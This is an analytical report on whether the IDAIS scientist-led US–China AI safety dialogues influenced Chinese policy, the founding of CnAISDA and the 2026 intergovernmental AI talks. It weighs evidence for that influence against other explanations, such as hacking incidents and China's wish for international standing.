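Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, held unofficial workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from 1971. He invited politicians, editors and directors of think tanks, who had influence but no official role in negotiations. One group met repeatedly from 1990 to 1993, finishing just before the Oslo agreement was announced. Kelman believed that the workshops had produced people who could negotiate with the other side, supplied ideas for the official talks and improved the political mood. He was judging his own work, but many others also credit the workshops. The Oslo agreement didn't last, and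 some critics say the workshops reached too few people to build wider support for peace. The same criticism could be made of IDAIS, which works almost entirely through eminent people.

It is hard to trace how ideas pass from unofficial talks to official ones, even for researchers who set out to do it. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023), which examines the wars in Yemen and Syria, includes an appendix on the methodological problems of tracking this transfer.

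IDAIS is much better connected to the Chinese government than to the American one. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists three other signatories, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Yao, among the leaders of CnAISDA. The scientists also met senior Chinese officials at both meetings in China. According to IDAIS, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. This is encouraging, but it may have been the politeness expected of hosts.

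IDAIS's accounts of its first four meetings name no serving US federal official. The best-connected American signatory may be Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who signed in Venice. Washington is also a harder audience. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part only at working level in a United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026, and that the US speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

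Founders Pledge has paid for one attempt to fill the gap. Its Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks plans to bring organisers of unofficial dialogues to the National Academies in Washington twice a year to brief officials from bodies such as the State Department and the National Security Council. The charity also wants to reduce duplication, because several dialogues have invited the same leading Chinese experts to discuss similar topics. Burgess and Burgess warn that such people burn out after repeatedly saying the same things to the same people.

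The handbooks advise choosing participants who know powerful people and who will look beyond official positions, but an adviser to a ministry has good reason to keep to the official position. Confidentiality only partly solves this. Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could hide the guest list from governments, and an official can always ask an adviser what happened, as Soviet officials asked their Pugwash delegates. Independent scientists can speak more freely but may have less influence, so Guest and colleagues want participants to know how little influence some of the others have. Otherwise they may feel betrayed when another participant's company or government does the opposite of what that person said at the meeting.

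### Three possible harms

Talking about danger can make AI more attractive. A scientist who warns that a system could cause a catastrophe also has to argue that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners will mainly want to have it first. Guest and colleagues had seen this reaction repeatedly among people they knew in policy and research. Their safeguard is to focus on accidents that could hurt everyone and spend little time on military uses such as cyberattacks.

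The London meeting was largely about cyberattacks. The signatories of its statement reduced the danger of attracting military interest by writing about criminals and terrorists, whom both governments have reason to fear, and by asking that research on biological defence avoid creating new means of attack. But they also wrote that advanced AI can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, which a military planner could read as a reason to buy more of it. Such planners probably knew this already by 2026, so the statement may have added little to their interest.

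A second harm is that participants lose influence at home. Burgess and Burgess note that people who talk to the enemy often look like traitors to their own communities, which is why many organisers keep their work quiet. Officials may also suspect scientists of conducting foreign policy without permission. Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, limit discussion to AI rather than wider relations between the countries, and invite people from several countries with varied opinions of China and the United States. IDAIS follows most of this advice, but its signatories cannot keep their involvement secret.

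Scientists might also give away technical knowledge. This could help a rival, speed up development before safety research is ready, or increase the number of developers who must agree on any restraint. Employers who fear leaks may refuse to let their staff attend. Guest and colleagues propose rules against sharing technical details, careful selection of participants, and discussion of concepts instead of methods. They also suggest leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems, unless their presence is particularly valuable. IDAIS has not gone that far, since an Anthropic researcher and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun both signed in Shanghai.

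Guest and colleagues consider this risk small, because researchers who want to share a discovery can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who want to keep it secret will be especially careful in front of a rival. This argument is convincing for discussions of red lines but less so for joint testing, where participants may need to show each other how they elicit a model's dangerous abilities.

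### The sceptics' case

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) supports scientist-led talks and cites the Beijing dialogue as a good example, but cautions that policymakers can co-opt or reframe the work of supposedly independent experts, or blame them. It adds that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Two governments could therefore welcome the same sentence about "safety" and mean different things by it.

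A security specialist could take this further, because Chinese signatories, unlike Western ones, mostly cannot criticise their own government and companies in public. A joint statement might therefore increase the pressure for restraint in Washington while putting little on Beijing, even if every signatory is sincere.

The organisers' best reply is that an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, so each country benefits when its rival understands the danger better. Guest and colleagues add that the United States and China, like other rivals, have often talked to reduce shared risks. This answers the objection to talking but not the worry about one-sided restraint.

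How serious that worry is depends on what the scientists ask for. Much of the London text concerns measures that a country would want whatever its rival did, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from attack or screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, so the worry has little force there. It is much more serious for red lines on how capable a system may become, because a government could safely accept them only if it could check that the other side was keeping to them.

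## What has happened in Chinese and US–China policy since 2023

There is more evidence that IDAIS gave scientists access to officials than that officials used the scientists' ideas, and there is least evidence that policies changed because of them. Each needs separate evidence, because an official can meet a scientist and ignore the advice, or borrow a phrase from a declaration without changing any rule.

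### Access to officials

In China, the scientists have real access to officials, whom they met in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Chen Jining, the party secretary who met Hinton in Shanghai, sits on the Politburo, which consists of the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. But Chen was greeting a group of conference guests, and Hinton, as a famous Nobel laureate, could probably have met him without IDAIS.

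Ya-Qin Zhang goes further and says that governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS texts. As one of the four original conveners, he is well placed to know but also has a reason to think well of the project. "Used" could mean that officials read a text, quoted it, or wrote a regulation because of it. His claim needs support from documents or from people with less at stake.

### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

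The most detailed account of how such ideas move inside China is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. According to the study, CnAISDA was the work of policy entrepreneurs, people who use their expertise and connections to move an idea into government policy.

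Three of these people had signed IDAIS statements. Andrew Yao had scientific prestige and a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He had told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying had worked in the foreign ministry and became CnAISDA's public advocate, although its website does not list her.

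Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This created an opportunity in China, where several groups competed to become the national equivalent. In July 2024 the party leadership set a goal of building an AI safety supervision system, but did not say which risks it meant. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in Paris in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among the competing groups.

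Singer and colleagues call Bletchley a "watershed" and trace the Chinese institute to it. They mention the Oxford statement as one of several events before the summit. When they summarise what made AI safety a legitimate concern in China, they name Bletchley and a one-sentence warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but not IDAIS. This is plausible, because other countries' institutes gave Beijing a reason to create its own that no scientists' declaration could have given it. IDAIS probably had more influence on what China's representatives said than on China's decision to send them.

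The study gives IDAIS a modest role, which is more credible because readers might expect the study to favour IDAIS. Guest and one of SAIF's founders co-wrote the 2023 report on dialogues, and Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement.

The best trace of the scientists' ideas is in a document that CnAISDA shared at its launch. It cites "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" and calls for agreement on red lines, the subject of the Beijing statement. The English version also asks for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and scientists had discussed such thresholds in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese version calls for *further* scientific consensus on red lines, which implies that some already existed, but it asks only for early warning, without thresholds. That is a weaker request, because a threshold sets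 the point at which a government should act.

So advisers did carry ideas toward the government, as the theory predicts, but only as far as CnAISDA, whose relationship to the government is unclear. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, it did not test models itself, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

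Domestic policy had moved less. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under ministry guidance. These are a domestic version of the promises developers made at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, so they are better evidence of the influence of official summits than of IDAIS.

### Xi Jinping and "loss of control"

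In July 2026 Xi spoke in person at Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time and referred to AI "loss of control" (*shikong*). The phrase is central to the IDAIS statements, but specialists disagree about what he meant by it. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects several of their views.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she is not sure he shares AI safety researchers' worries. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which might mean he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before gave human control a broader meaning that included preserving people's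 judgement and power as AI spreads.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group found the position of the passage more telling than its wording, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it briefly in a list, and Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu sees a meaningful shift but does not know whether action will follow. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China is more confident that it will. Xi called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response, and she expects more testing of models before release and tighter limits on what companies can publish.

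Some of this language is older than the speech. A Politburo study session called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response in April 2025. Ethical norms that China's science ministry published in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, included the demand that AI stay under human control. Xue chaired the advisory body that produced the norms. This is good evidence that Chinese experts can put ideas into official documents, and also evidence that they could do so without a dialogue with foreigners. Agreement from people like Hinton and Bengio may have strengthened their case at home, but the public record doesn't show how much.

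Open-weight models are a harder test, because the delays that the London signatories wanted would require China to give something up. In Shanghai, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Fu had defended the same position in a February 2025 newspaper article, arguing directly against Bengio. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese models, but the motive could be to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

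### The official talks of 2026

The two governments had held talks and reached agreements on AI before 2026. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* lists both countries' signing of the Bletchley declaration, joint resolutions at the United Nations, one round of official talks, and an agreement to limit the use of AI in control systems for nuclear weapons. The official talks took place in May 2024, and no second round followed for more than two years.

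President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's announcement that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks. In remarks quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. It is not clear which side asked for the talks first. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators believed Washington had sought the AI talks planned for September because it feared it was losing the race, though they would naturally prefer that version.

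Washington initiated the incident channel, which Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet replied. According to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's top two AI powers.

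Less than a week later both governments announced that they had agreed to it. They also announced a regular dialogue, but described it differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and promises another exchange "by November". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November". In the theory behind IDAIS, official talks start from a vocabulary that scientists have already agreed on, but these talks started without an agreed name for their subject.

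On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state media account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI risks and for human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Neither article mentions a session of the new dialogue, so it is uncertain whether the November exchange took place.

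None of these official announcements credits scientists, although governments seldom credit outsiders. Some of their content resembles what IDAIS had asked for. The Venice signatories wanted national authorities to tell each other about incidents, and the London signatories wanted testing before release. But governments had used hotlines since the Cold War, so any diplomat could have suggested one, and developers were testing models before release long before London. Showing influence would require finding an official who took the idea from the scientists, or a detail too specific to have come from elsewhere.

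### Other reasons for the change

The simplest explanation for when AI safety returned to the US–China agenda is concern about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it could find and exploit software flaws. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published as the May summit began, linked AI safety's return to Mythos. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University pointed to a growing number of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems. Later that month the United States proposed a channel for reporting serious incidents.

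This explanation also accounts for why the London declaration and Bessent's remarks in May both concerned dangerous capabilities reaching non-state actors. The scientists had met in April, so Bessent could have heard about their discussions, but he and the scientists were more likely reacting to the same models. Hacking explains less about why China set up its safety association, since it did so more than a year before Mythos.

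Lu attributes the change in Beijing to Chinese models having caught up. While they lagged, leaders could treat the dangers of advanced models as distant. Now a Chinese company could be the first to have a serious accident. Singer and colleagues made a similar point in 2025, adding that a failure inside China would worry its leaders more than one in a foreign product that most Chinese people cannot use. Lu's explanation fits the gradual change in Xi's language between 2025 and 2026.

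China also wants international standing. Singer and colleagues think officials supported CnAISDA mainly because they wanted to take part in global discussions. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Schaefer sees as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Wanting this standing gives China a reason to sound responsible about AI, whatever its leaders privately believe.

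Scientists may still have a part in this last explanation. Lu mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which over 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed in 2025, and argues that China gains from showing such people that it shares their concerns. If so, scientists influence Beijing because it wants to impress them, but this influence is weak if speeches are enough to do that.

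These explanations do not rule out a role for IDAIS. A government shocked by an AI incident needs advisers who have already thought about what to do, and the dialogues may have prepared some. But the shocks explain when policy changed, which the dialogues alone do not, since IDAIS had published its red lines more than two years before the talks resumed.

### Former officials and the route into Washington

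Another unofficial dialogue, between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has a more obvious route to American officials. The two have held talks on AI and national security for years. Fu leads the Tsinghua centre, so the Chinese side overlaps with IDAIS, but the American side does not seem to consist mainly of computer scientists. In April 2024, a month before the governments met, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote about laying the groundwork for official talks. Hass had been President Obama's China director at the National Security Council, and Kahl a senior Pentagon official under President Biden.

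People like this know which office handles a proposal and what would make its lawyers object, and they can return to government. Their subject is also closer than IDAIS's to what Trump and Xi have discussed. Limits on AI in nuclear control systems and human involvement in military decisions are national security matters, whereas IDAIS has concentrated on the models themselves. This overlap does not show that the Brookings group caused either agreement, and advisers to Obama and Biden may have few friends in Trump's White House. In July 2026 Hass recorded Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast about US–China dialogue, in Geneva on the sidelines of a United Nations conference on AI.

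IDAIS has fewer known contacts in Washington, and politics has made it harder to find more. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The US government has also put BAAI, which co-hosted the second dialogue, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so American officials would have reason to be careful about receiving advice from IDAIS.

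The approach that worked in 2026 went through the Treasury. Bessent was already negotiating with China on trade, and he proposed the incident channel to the same officials. Scientists who hope to influence that process would have to reach economic officials, who may give little weight to a warning signed by computer scientists.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former US officials' view that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument from American interests may have wider appeal because it can persuade people who do not trust China at all, but it could also make Chinese scientists more cautious about what they say.

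### The argument over influence

The optimistic case does not depend on a treaty. Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about AI safety can spread into different political systems when they suit each country's interests, and that such influence may last longer than a rigid international framework. CnAISDA is their main example. On this view, foreign scientists help by giving Chinese colleagues arguments and status to use at home, and Xi's later speech is the kind of result optimists would hope for.

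A sceptic can reply that the ideas spread only where adopting them requires little sacrifice. In 2025 the study found that CnAISDA had not yet produced substantive domestic safety rules, and a year later Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. Optimists answer that institutions come first, because if an accident frightens the leadership, it will turn to experts who are already in place. Schaefer's forecast is a fairly clear test, because compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities would be a real change in policy. Even then, someone would have to show that the dialogues contributed to it.

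The sceptics have more evidence on the American side. Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and Bessent said afterwards that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The same week, the administration tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips. It seems the administration accepts some shared risks but still prefers to race.

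Xiao, deputy director of CISS, thinks that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The incident channel is evidence for this, because two governments that distrust each other agreed to it within days. But her centre runs unofficial dialogues, so it benefits when people believe in them. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is more cautious. He says that past official efforts turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes, and that trust remains low on both sides.
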